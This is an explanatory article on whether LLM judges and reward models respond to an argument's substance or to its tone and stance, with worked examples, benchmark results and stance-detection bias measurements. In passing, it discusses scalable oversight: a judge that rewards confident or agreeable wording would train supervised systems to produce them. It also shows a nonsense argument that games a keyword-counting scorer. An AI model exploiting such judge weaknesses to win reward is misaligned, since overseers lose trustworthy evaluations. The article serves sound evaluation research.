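# Do LLM judges track argument substance or surface stance and tone?

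## What an LLM judge should reward, and how to test it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted to score a text or choose the better of two. People use such judges to grade student work, rank research ideas and compare chatbots, and AI developers use their verdicts to train other models. They do so mostly to save money, since a judge can mark thousands of answers while a person reads a handful. But a confident or agreeable text may earn a high mark whatever it argues. One way to check is to change the wording and see if the mark moves, but this takes some care because it isn't always obvious what the mark should depend on.

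### Judges and reward models

A judge usually either scores a single text, say 7 out of 10 (pointwise scoring), or picks the better of two texts, sometimes with the option of a tie (pairwise comparison). *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of judges on students' mathematics, links pointwise scoring with grading against a rubric (a list of what a good answer should contain) and pairwise comparison with collecting preferences. Comparison has an advantage when no reference answer exists. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Justice or Prejudice?* that a single score then has little to anchor it and shifts easily with context.

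The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints the judge prompt from MT-Bench, an early and widely used chatbot test. The prompt tells the judge to compare two answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then give a short explanation and a verdict. It also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but it doesn't say to ignore tone or stance. The instruction to consider level of detail conflicts slightly with the instruction to ignore length.

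A reward model also judges answers. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of a text into a single number, and train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as preferred. The reward model can then pick the best of several drafts or supply the training signal for another model, which gradually shifts towards whatever scores highly. The second use is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike a prompted judge, a reward model gets its criteria from its training data, and it usually gives no explanation, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes. So developers can't simply tell a standard reward model to disregard tone, and have to change the data or the training.

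The two roles increasingly overlap. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, using an LLM judge's rubric scores as the reward, and repeated the training with five different judges. Changing only the judge made the results vary substantially.

Judges also matter for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. The term goes back to Amodei and colleagues in 2016. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that they framed the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training. In many proposals, another model acts as a judge and assesses the work that people cannot follow. A judge that rewarded confident wording or agreeable conclusions would then train the supervised system to produce them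 in work that no person is checking.

### From choices to scores

A pile of pairwise choices is not yet a ranking. The usual way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and if A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

For example:

- A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons, so a/b = 75/25 = 3.
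- B beats C in 80 of 100, so b/c = 80/20 = 4; hence a/c = 12, and A should beat C 12/13 of the time, about 92%.

Nobody had to compare A with C. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) apply the method by having LLM judges compare arguments on the same topic two at a time. A tie counts as one win for each side, and the model uses the results to estimate each argument's strength.

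Reward models rest on the same formula with the strengths on a logarithmic scale. If r is the logarithm of a strength, the probability that A beats B depends only on the gap between their two values of r:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r of A − r of B))

In training, the penalty for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model assigned to the human's choice. Suppose the two scores differ by 1.1, roughly ln 3. If the preferred answer scored higher, P is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.29. If the rejected answer scored higher, P is 0.25 and the penalty is 1.39. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

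Giving each item a single score is a strong simplification, and real votes depart from it. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but the two models' results against shared opponents imply only 60.3%. The explanation in choice theory is that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so those details count for more than usual. This probably matters for testing judges too. When a judge sees a calm and an angry version of one argument side by side, the anger is almost the only difference, so the judge may react to it more strongly than if it had scored the two texts separately.

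The formula also does not record why A won. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a human labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Such a vote affects the strengths exactly as a vote cast for a better reason does.

### Substance, stance and tone

Take a short argument about an invented road:

*The council should probably lower the limit on Mill Road from 50 to 30 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and in eleven of last year's fourteen crashes the driver braked too late.*

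Here are five rewrites.

| Version | Text | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | It's maddening! Fourteen crashes on Mill Road last year, eleven with a driver who braked too late, and braking distance grows with the square of speed. The council should probably drop the limit from 50 to 30 km/h. | Tone |
| Cheerful | Good news for Mill Road: dropping the limit from 50 to 30 km/h is probably the right move! Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and in eleven of last year's fourteen crashes the driver braked too late. | Tone |
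| Overconfident | The council must lower the limit on Mill Road from 50 to 30 km/h, beyond any doubt. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and in eleven of last year's fourteen crashes the driver braked too late. | Tone, and arguably substance |
| Stripped of reasons | The council should probably lower the limit on Mill Road from 50 to 30 km/h. Road safety matters to every family here, and the present limit does not serve them well. | Substance |
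| Opposite conclusion | The council should probably keep the limit on Mill Road at 50 km/h. Slower traffic delays the buses, and in eleven of last year's fourteen crashes the cars were already below 30 km/h. | Stance, and substance with it |

A text's substance is its claims, reasons, evidence and inferences, which a fair paraphrase preserves. Its stance is the position it takes on a stated target (for, against or neither). Its tone is the emotion and confidence that the wording expresses, whatever the stance. Tone, like length and formatting, normally counts as a surface feature, meaning that it can change while the substance stays the same.

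Stance and tone can differ, but they are easy to confuse because people often sound annoyed about things they oppose. The political scientist Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines stance as how someone would answer a proposition and sentiment as positive or negative emotion. Burnham's example, "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", is happy in tone but against Trump. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) offers "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy.

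The overconfident rewrite is harder to classify. "Probably" was part of the original claim, so deleting it changes the tone and also commits the writer to more than the evidence supports. Reversing the conclusion means the rewrite needs new reasons, since reasons for lowering a limit are not reasons for keeping it. Experimenters try to build counterfactual pairs, two texts that differ as far as possible in only one feature, but often find that a second feature has changed too.

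Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, with edits that were not meant to change the meaning. They padded scientific claims with phrases such as "as is well known". For 67.4% of 46 padded items, most of their human annotators thought that one version claimed more than the other. After the team filtered out such phrases, the figure fell to 10.9%.

### Three questions for a test

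A test of a judge can ask three things:

1. Invariance: does the score stay put when only the surface changes?
2. Sensitivity: does the score move when the substance changes?
3. Conflict: which wins when a strong argument in poor packaging meets a weak one in good packaging?

Most early work concentrated on invariance. Ye and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to make them longer, add a fake citation or change their mood (one example reads "Regrettably, 3.11 > 3.8", which is false), and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. It is a bad sign if scores shift under such edits, but stable scores are harder to interpret, because a judge that gives every text a 7, which Chen and colleagues compare to a thermometer stuck at one reading, is also perfectly invariant.

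Averaging invariance and sensitivity into one grade doesn't help either. The judge that always answers 7 has invariance 1 and sensitivity 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Both average 0.5, though both are useless. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a toolkit for testing judges, accordingly includes paraphrases and layout changes that should leave the score unchanged, as well as edits that should flip the decision.

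The gap between the two measures can be large. Chen and colleagues gave seven judges scientific claims with small edits, and had three human annotators decide which edits changed how much a claim asserted. At settings chosen to keep every judge steady under surface edits, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of those edits on average, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that changed what was asserted. They changed it after 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier and 21% of edits that deleted a hedge. The best of the seven, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed more than two in five of the meaningful changes. All seven are among their makers' smaller or faster models, so the figures may not apply to flagship models, but they show that a judge can be steady under surface edits and still miss many changes in substance.

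We need the conflict test because a judge may respond to both substance and presentation. If tone moves the score by half a point and a missing reason moves it by three, tone will seldom change which text wins. If those effects were reversed, the judge would regularly pick the wrong text, even though it passes a sensitivity test. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a separate measure for each of the three questions. In one setting, it reports that a specialised paper-reviewing model had almost no reaction to style and none to substance.

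### A worked example

The same logic applies to stance. Suppose an experimenter writes a strong and a weak argument for a conclusion that the judge model endorses when asked directly ("welcome"), and a strong and a weak argument for a conclusion on the same topic that it rejects ("unwelcome"). The experimenter tells the judge to rate only the reasoning. The scores below, out of 10, are invented.

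| | Welcome conclusion | Unwelcome conclusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Weak argument | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 7.5 | 4.5 | |

The effect of argument strength is the difference between the row averages, 7 − 5 = 2 points. The effect of the conclusion is the difference between the column averages, 7.5 − 4.5 = 3 points. This judge responds to argument strength, but more to whether the conclusion is welcome. Rating an argument by whether one believes its conclusion is called belief bias, and people are prone to it too.

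The table already includes the conflict test. The weak argument with the welcome conclusion gets 7 and the strong one with the unwelcome conclusion gets 6, so the weaker argument wrongly scores one point higher. That point is the difference between the effect of the conclusion (3) and the effect of argument strength (2).

On the other diagonal, the two effects add together. The strong, welcome argument scores 8 and the weak, unwelcome one scores 3, so the gap is 5 points, the sum of the two effects (2 + 3). If a collection contains mostly these two kinds of text, the judge will look excellent, and adding more texts of the same kinds won't show how much of the gap came from the conclusion.

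The averages also don't show that strength adds 3 points when the conclusion is unwelcome (6 − 3) but only 1 point when it is welcome (8 − 7). A judge like this penalizes flaws in arguments for positions it rejects more heavily than similar flaws in other arguments. Four texts prove very little, since one of them may be badly written. A real experiment would average over many topics and several versions of each argument.

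### When tone and stance carry information

The table counts the 3-point effect as a fault, but whether it is one depends on the judge's instructions. For example, the argument "all mammals live on land; whales are mammals; so whales live on land" is valid, but its conclusion is false. A judge told to rate only the inference should give it full marks, and lowering the score because of the false conclusion would be a bias. If the judge is told to rate accuracy, it should lower the score, and it would be right to use the false conclusion as a clue, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise.

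A judge has less justification for letting stance affect its score when the question is contested. No fact about Mill Road settles how a council should weigh late buses against crashes, so a student who argues for the less popular side should not lose marks for it. Many real topics involve both disputed values and checkable facts, and for these it can be hard to say how much of a stance effect is legitimate.

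Tone raises the same problem. Researchers usually divide argument quality into three parts, which Ocampo and colleagues set out. Logical quality depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, rhetorical quality on whether the argument would persuade its audience, and dialectical quality on whether it helps to resolve the disagreement, for example by answering objections. Appropriate tone is part of rhetorical quality, as are clarity and emotional appeal. Under the definitions in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), an appropriate style must be proportionate to the issue. By that standard, some anger about fourteen crashes may be appropriate, but the same anger about a misspelt street sign would count against the writer.

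Whether an edit is "only surface" depends on the criterion. Under Chen and colleagues' definitions, a shift from formal to casual wording should not change the verdict if the judge is rating how well a claim fits its evidence, but should change it if the judge is rating tone. An experimenter therefore has to choose the criterion and state it in the prompt before deciding which edits should matter. This is often impossible with a reward model, because its training pairs record which answer someone preferred, and that person may have weighed the facts, reasoning and manner together.

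## How well judges match human ratings of arguments

Researchers usually check an LLM judge by comparing its ratings with people's. On arguments, most models agree with people only moderately, though a few agree with individual raters about as well as the raters agree with each other. The reasons for this agreement are harder to identify, because human ratings also correlate with length, tone and the rater's existing beliefs.

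### Taking an argument apart and judging its worth

Argument mining means finding the parts of an argument and the relations between them. A typical system cuts the text into units, labels each one (as a claim or a premise, for example), and then decides which units support or attack which. Suppose the original Mill Road argument ended with one more sentence: "The buses would run later, but only by a minute." It would then break down like this:

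| Unit | Role | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The council should probably lower the limit | Claim | |
| 2. Braking distance grows with the square of speed | Premise | Supports 1 |
| 3. In eleven of fourteen crashes the driver braked too late | Premise | Supports 1 |
| 4. The buses would run later | Objection | Attacks 1 |
| 5. Only by a minute | Reply | Attacks 4 |

This table would look the same if the writer had made up the crash figures. Deciding whether the argument is any good is a separate job, called argument quality assessment. Ocampo and colleagues take their criteria for it from a 2017 scheme by Henning Wachsmuth and co-workers, which also counts the writer's credibility and the order of the material towards rhetorical quality. Each dimension raises different questions about Mill Road, for example:

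| Dimension | A question about Mill Road |
|---|---|
| Logical | Would the eleven drivers have stopped in time at 30 km/h? |
| Rhetorical | Does the writer come across as someone who knows the road? |
| Dialectical | Will bus passengers accept the reply about one minute? |

### Scores on 46 tasks

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) puts 46 existing tasks from 33 datasets into a common format and sorts them into five skills: mining, perspective (for example, whether a conclusion is for or against a topic), quality, reasoning and generation. It tests ten open-weight models (those with published trained parameters) from the Mistral, Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Phi families, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for comparison.

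The scores below are macro F1, where 1 is perfect. For each label, F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores, counting every label equally. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Mining | Perspective | Quality | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.378 | 0.476 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
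| Qwen3 32B | 0.415 | 0.533 | 0.394 | 0.484 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.388 | 0.486 | 0.377 | 0.387 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.490 | 0.552 | 0.419 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.536 | 0.607 | 0.440 | 0.556 |
| GPT-4.1 with four examples | 0.597 | 0.664 | 0.477 | 0.560 |

(Generation is missing because its scores measure similarity to a reference text, which isn't comparable.)

Ajjour and colleagues conclude that quality assessment is the hardest skill. It also improves least with model size. The large Llama scores 0.137 higher than the small one on reasoning but only 0.042 higher on quality. In the Mistral and DeepSeek families, the larger model did slightly worse on quality than the smaller one.

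The averages combine very different tasks, though. Some have two possible answers, one has thirteen, and some mining tasks require the model to mark the exact stretch of text. Comparing tasks with the same number of options is fairer. In one reasoning task, the model sees a claim and must choose which of two unstated premises makes the argument work. (For Mill Road, the right choice might be "drivers will obey the new limit".) Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.865 on this task without examples. On three tasks that involved choosing the better of two arguments or claims, it scored 0.570, 0.621 and 0.535, where random guessing would score about 0.5 if both answers were equally common.

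So this model is much better at identifying how an argument's parts connect than at predicting which argument people will rate as better. The second task may have less predictable answers, since people can disagree about which argument is better even when they understand both.

Some low scores come from cruder faults. Mistral 22B answered "better" in 2,669 of 3,000 comparisons, and when rating single arguments it chose the middle label 83% of the time. Other errors are debatable. One test item is the argument that there must be objective right and wrong, because otherwise nobody could condemn torturing babies for fun. The dataset labels this an appeal to emotion, and Llama 3.3 70B lost the point for calling it a false dilemma, which seems reasonable.

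### What kappa measures

Many of these studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa (κ) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a judge and a person each choose between A and B in 100 pairs, both choose A half the time, and they agree on 70. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

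Kappa depends heavily on how often each rater uses each answer. If both choose A in 90 of the 100 pairs, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Agreement on 85 pairs would then give a kappa of only 0.17. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, the three annotators ranked the three systems in the same order, but the chance-corrected figures were low because almost all the ratings were at the top of the scale.

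### Choosing the stronger of two arguments

Ocampo and colleagues gave 12 open-weight models 13,952 pairs of short arguments from an online debate portal. They asked each model which argument was "logically", "rhetorically" or "dialectically" stronger, and it had to answer A, B or Tie. They used one prompt with only this question, one that added three solved examples, and one that added the criteria for the dimension being judged and an instruction to think step by step. Each model judged every pair three times, and they used its majority answer.

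Llama 3.3 70B with solved examples did best, with a reported kappa of 0.493. Its Bradley-Terry ranking of the arguments had correlations with the human ranking of 0.473 (Pearson, which compares scores), 0.477 (Spearman, which compares rank orders) and 0.327 (Kendall). The Kendall figure means that the two rankings put about 66% of pairs of arguments in the same order.

The model agreed with human raters about equally well on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, with reported kappas of 0.493, 0.493 and 0.494 and Spearman correlations of 0.479, 0.488 and 0.464. These scores lack the gap between logic and rhetoric that one might expect from a judge that follows surface features, but they don't show that the model can tell the dimensions apart. A model that always picked the argument it found better overall would also get equal scores if the human raters did much the same. The prompts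 never told the models to set the other dimensions aside, and Ocampo and colleagues warn that a model might mistake confident phrasing for logical strength. It would help to know whether the model's logical verdicts predict people's logical verdicts better than they predict people's rhetorical verdicts.

The kappa of 0.493 also looks too high. In the same results, random guessing scores about 0.29 and always answering A scores between 0.41 and 0.44, but both should score about 0 under the ordinary formula. In the study's counts for logical quality, the human raters chose A, B and Tie in 44.6%, 41.0% and 14.4% of pairs, and Llama did so in 64.7%, 31.4% and 3.8%. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.42. With observed agreement of 0.53, kappa is about 0.19, and it is almost the same for the other two dimensions.

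The correlations are more trustworthy here because random guessing scores close to 0 on them. The raw agreement of 53% also slightly understates how well Llama matches the human raters, because Llama rarely declared a tie. Even so, on pairs where the human rater picked a winner, Llama can have picked the same one at most about 64% of the time.

How good that is depends on how often two people would agree, which can't be measured from this dataset because only one crowdworker judged each pair. Other work suggests that people may not agree often. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared 180 pairs of legal arguments, each pair arguing the same side of the same case, and agreed on 100 of them (56%).

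Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B agree with each other much more than with people. Their rankings have a Pearson correlation of about 0.83, but neither correlates above 0.48 with the human ranking. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* found the same pattern among its three judges. Adding a second judge may therefore provide less independent evidence than it seems to.

### Debate speeches

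*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of the human ceiling. It uses 631 opening speeches, averaging about 600 words, that IBM had collected to evaluate its debating system, Project Debater. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. The speeches came from expert debaters and several automatic systems, including one built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

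The researchers measured agreement between pairs of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, using weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Then they replaced one annotator in each pair with a model and measured agreement again. Some of the 23 models reached the human level, and Qwen2.5 72B slightly exceeded it. By this measure, an LLM judge can stand in fairly well for an additional human rater on this task.

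Strong judges nevertheless gave lower scores than people did. Qwen2.5 72B gave the human speeches about 4 on average, close to people's scores, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. Such differences in scoring also make kappa a poor way to rank the judges. Llama 3.1 8B has a higher kappa than Llama 3.1 70B because the spread of its scores is closer to people's, even though the 70B model orders the speeches more like people do.

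The harsh marks may even be a sign that the judges track substance. Sternlicht and colleagues note that GPT-2's speeches may flow better than speeches assembled from human-written arguments but argue less well. If people were lenient because the text was fluent, a judge that followed the substance should give lower marks than they did. But the judges might just be harder on anything that reads badly, and the scores can't separate these two explanations.

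In a follow-up, however, five of the best judges scored new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the expert debaters. GPT-4.1 may well argue better, but Sternlicht and colleagues name style as a possible cause. GPT-4.1's speeches had neat paragraphs and a clear structure, while the experts' were transcripts of people talking. No human raters scored the new speeches.

### A program that counts "because"

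Newer models agree much more closely with human ratings on at least one dataset. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 94 pairs of arguments. GPT-5.5 picked the argument that people had rated higher 90% of the time.

They also had language models turn the quality criteria into ordinary computer programs, which scored the arguments without using a language model. The nine programs got between 67% and 91%, and seven got at least 76%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the best one with access to some text-analysis tools.

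These programs do not understand arguments. The one GPT-5.5 wrote without extra tools, which got 81%, rates cogency (logical quality) on a scale of 0 to 10. It gives points for a length of at least 40 words, for words like "because", "therefore", "study" and "however", and for repeating words from the question. If the question is whether the council should lower the limit on Mill Road, this nonsense gets 10 out of 10:

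*The council should lower the limit on Mill Road because a study of turnips reported heavy rain in March. However, some critics prefer soup. According to survey data, most Tuesdays are longer than ducks; therefore, since the moon is made of old bicycles, the limit must fall.*

In real arguments, people who use words like "because" usually go on to give a reason, which is why the program works as well as it does. These words become a bad clue, though, when someone writes to get a high score.

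We can't tell from GPT-5.5's 90% whether it follows the reasoning, because a program that certainly doesn't can score equally well. The similar scores also don't show that GPT-5.5 works like the program. The test is small (each pair changes the score by about one percentage point), the 91% is the best of nine attempts, and Dhole and colleagues warn that the models may have memorized parts of this old public dataset.

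The answer format also affects results. The small model Qwen3 14B got 65% when it answered yes or no to each criterion and 90% when it scored each criterion from 1 to 10. The yes-or-no version produced 17 ties, which explains much of the gap. Neither figure alone measures how well the model judges arguments.

### What the human ratings follow

*Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) found that people tend to judge longer arguments to be better, which is direct evidence that their ratings go with surface features. Some dataset builders have responded by capping the length, in one case at 36 words, but the same paper notes that this leaves no room for deeper reasoning. A preference for longer arguments isn't necessarily a mistake, because they often contain more reasons.

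Tone also helps predict which arguments people find convincing. Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, trained a statistical model to make this prediction, and measures of sentiment were among the text features its predictions depended on most. This is a correlation, and angry or cheerful arguments may also differ from calm ones in the reasons they give.

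*I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of persuasion that used posts from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, cautions that annotators lean towards messages that fit their prior beliefs. An LLM judge that shared the raters' politics could therefore agree with them more often without considering the reasons in the arguments.

How well a judge matches human ratings can depend heavily on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The scores of one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. They seem to have rated something different from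 what the experts rated, because their scores varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. The gap may be smaller for arguments than for summaries, but the ratings in the pairwise study also came from crowdworkers.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Moderate agreement between a judge and human raters can mean that the judge is poor, that the raters disagree among themselves, or that the raters and the judge value different things. Ruling out the second explanation requires measuring how well the raters agree on the same items. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) did this before testing two judges. Its nine annotators had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so noise in their ratings could explain very little of any gap between them and the judges. *STRIVE* (2026) had people and a model rate how plausible sentences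 were. It tested whether the model's agreement with people was more than 0.05 kappa below people's agreement with each other, and found that it was not.

With several raters per item, there is also a formula for the best score a judge could hope for. If two single raters correlate at r, the average of k raters has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

and a judge's correlation with that average should not exceed about √R. For coherence, one of the qualities Narayanan's crowdworkers rated, r is 0.49 and k is 5. That gives R = 0.83 and a ceiling of 0.91, so noise can't be the reason why the judge scored only 0.03 on it. With a single rater of the same quality, the ceiling would fall to 0.70, and a correlation of 0.47 would look a good deal better than it does against a perfect score of 1.

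High reliability doesn't show that raters attended to substance, since five people who all reward length will agree closely. A second panel with different training can reveal this. It also helps to ask raters for their own view of the topic, as *I understand your perspective* did, and check whether the judge still matches the ratings of people who disagree with an argument's conclusion.

Another useful control is a scorer that uses only surface features, such as a word count or one of Dhole and colleagues' programs. The informative pairs are those where it and the judge choose differently, because agreement doesn't show which of them follows the reasoning. In the 94-pair test, GPT-5.5 made about nine errors and the best program about eight, so they disagreed on at most about 17 pairs. A conflict test, using pairs in which the better-argued text is also shorter and plainer, would be more informative.

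Finally, researchers can match the arguments before anyone rates them. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) took rated arguments from a debate portal, paired those that shared a topic and a stance, and kept the pairs that differed most in emotional appeal. This removes the effect of stance, but two arguments by different people still differ in their reasons as well as their emotion. Holding the reasons fixed requires rewriting the same argument in another tone.

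## Why stance detection confuses tone with position

A judge can be wrong about which side an argument is on before it weighs the argument's reasons. The judge may read an angry text in favour of a policy as opposing it. Researchers have studied this mistake for about a decade in work on stance detection, mostly on social media posts and without LLM judges in mind.

### The task

A stance-detection system has to label a text's stance on a given target, such as a person, a policy or a claim. Sentiment analysis labels only the emotion, so it needs no target. In simplified form, Aldayel and Magdy (2021), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, write the two tasks as:

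Sentiment(text) = positive, negative or neutral

Stance(text, given a target) = favour, against or neither

A text with one overall sentiment can take different stances on different targets. For example, "Lower the limit, but spare us the speed camera" supports the lower limit and opposes the camera.

In these invented examples, the target is the proposal to lower the limit on Mill Road.

| Case | Text | Tone of the words | Stance |
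|---|---|---|---|
| Anger at opponents | The people blocking the lower limit should be ashamed of themselves. | Negative | Favour |
| Polite opposition | Many thanks to the council for its careful work. I do hope it keeps the limit at 50. | Positive | Against |
| Sarcasm | Brilliant, even slower buses. Just what Mill Road needed! | Positive | Against |
| Negation | There is nothing dangerous, unfair or stupid about the lower limit. | Negative | Favour |
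| Quotation | "The lower limit is an outrage," says my neighbour, who hasn't read the crash reports. | Negative | Favour, probably |

In the first example, the anger is directed at something other than the target in question. In the last, the angry words are someone else's. Linguists distinguish between using words and mentioning them, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies this distinction to posts that answer hate speech or misinformation. Someone who repeats a false claim to rebut it writes much the same words as someone who spreads it, and informal posts often lack quotation marks. A classifier that misses the difference may flag the rebuttal as misinformation. An LLM judge could make a similar mistake with an essay that sets out the opposing case at length before answering it.

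### An early measurement

The first standard collection of tweets for stance detection came from a 2016 competition called SemEval. Aldayel and Magdy compared the sentiment and stance labels on 4,063 of its tweets, which covered atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion.

Only about 35% of the tweets in favour of a target had positive sentiment, so a program that identified support by positive sentiment would have missed about 65% of those tweets. More than 56% of all the tweets had negative sentiment, perhaps because people who write about contested topics are often complaining.

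Cramér's V, which measures how closely two sets of categories go together, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.12 for tone and stance. On some topics, tone and stance even leaned in opposite directions. Of the tweets about atheism, 60% were positive in tone but 63% opposed atheism. Of those about climate change, 50% were negative in tone while 59% agreed that it was a real concern, which makes sense because people who believe in a threat tend to sound worried.

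These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They describe how people wrote tweets, and a language model may or may not confuse tone with position.

### Measuring the confusion in language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, looked for the confusion in GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B. They used the SemEval tweets, P-Stance (tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders) and VAST (texts on many topics). Their measure of "sentiment-stance spurious correlation" takes three steps:

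1. Split the texts into positive, neutral and negative ones. SemEval already had sentiment labels, and GPT-4 supplied them for the other two datasets.
2. Within each group, find the model's recall for each stance, which is the share of texts with that true stance that the model labels correctly. Then take the standard deviation of these recalls.
3. Average the three standard deviations.

For K stance labels, the formulas are:

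RStd = √[ (1/K) × Σ (recall for stance i − mean recall)² ]

Bias-SSC = (RStd of positive texts + RStd of neutral texts + RStd of negative texts) / 3

Suppose that among negative texts a model correctly labels 90% of the "against" texts, 60% of the "neither" texts and 30% of the "favour" texts. The mean recall is 60%, so RStd is √[(30² + 0² + 30²)/3], or about 24.5. If the recalls are 50%, 60% and 70% among positive texts, RStd is about 8.2, and if they are all 60% among neutral texts, it is 0. Bias-SSC is the mean of the three RStd values, (24.5 + 8.2 + 0)/3, or about 10.9.

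The measure can give a poor score to a model that sentiment doesn't affect. A model with recalls of 90, 60 and 30 in every sentiment group would get 24.5, the worst result in this example. Li and colleagues found better evidence that sentiment matters in a separate comparison, where they subtracted the model's overall recall for each stance from its recall in each sentiment group. The models leaned towards "support" on positive texts and towards "against" on negative ones. This is still only a correlation, because the positive and negative groups contained different texts.

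The table gives Bias-SSC on a scale where recall runs from 0 to 100, so lower is better.

| Model and data | Plain instructions | Told that sentiment is a false cue | Shown four worked examples | Worked examples plus calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SemEval | 27.1 | 23.8 | 18.1 | 11.3 |
| GPT-3.5, P-Stance | 23.7 | 23.5 | 22.8 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5, VAST | 28.7 | 30.5 | 16.3 | 13.3 |
| LLaMA-2, SemEval | 17.8 | 19.2 | 27.5 | 9.6 |
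| LLaMA-2, P-Stance | 23.4 | 24.9 | 22.8 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA-2, VAST | 16.9 | 19.6 | 22.6 | 19.9 |

(For LLaMA-2 on VAST with plain instructions, the paper gives 23.9 in another place.)

Telling the models that sentiment was a false cue hardly helped. Bias-SSC rose in four of the six cases and fell in two. Worked examples with reasoning helped GPT-3.5 a lot on two datasets but made LLaMA-2 worse on the same two. If judges behave similarly, adding "ignore the tone" to the prompt may not help much, though these models are old and newer ones follow instructions better.

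The calibration method adds a much smaller model, RoBERTa, and leaves the LLM unchanged. RoBERTa reads the text together with the LLM's answer and explanation, and outputs a corrected label. Li and colleagues trained it on labelled texts and on two kinds of rewrites by GPT-3.5. One kind changed the words and the sentiment but kept the stance, while the other reversed the stance. RoBERTa could thus learn to keep the same label when only the tone changes.

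Bias-SSC fell in all six cases and F1 rose by between 3 and 12 points out of 100, compared with the worked-example answers that the small model started from. The rewrites that kept the stance seem essential. Without them, Bias-SSC for GPT-3.5 on VAST was 26.5, higher than with no calibration. Some of the gain in F1 may come from training on labelled texts, however. The LLM itself doesn't change, so it would make the same misreadings if used as a judge without the correction.

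### What newer models get right

Models have become better at distinguishing a text's stances on different targets. In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o separately for sentiment and stance, on data that included 126 tweets naming both Biden and Trump. They concluded that LLMs can distinguish stances on different people in the same text, although models with extra training on hand-scored tweets did better.

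The best recent stance detection scores are high. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year, none of which were topics in the training data. The best systems reached an average F1 of 0.90 on women driving and 0.94 on the other two topics, where the best baseline, Qwen2.5 72B with plain instructions, got 0.74 and 0.75. The winner on women driving combined the votes of six LLMs, including GPT-5.6 and Claude models, so a single judge might do worse.

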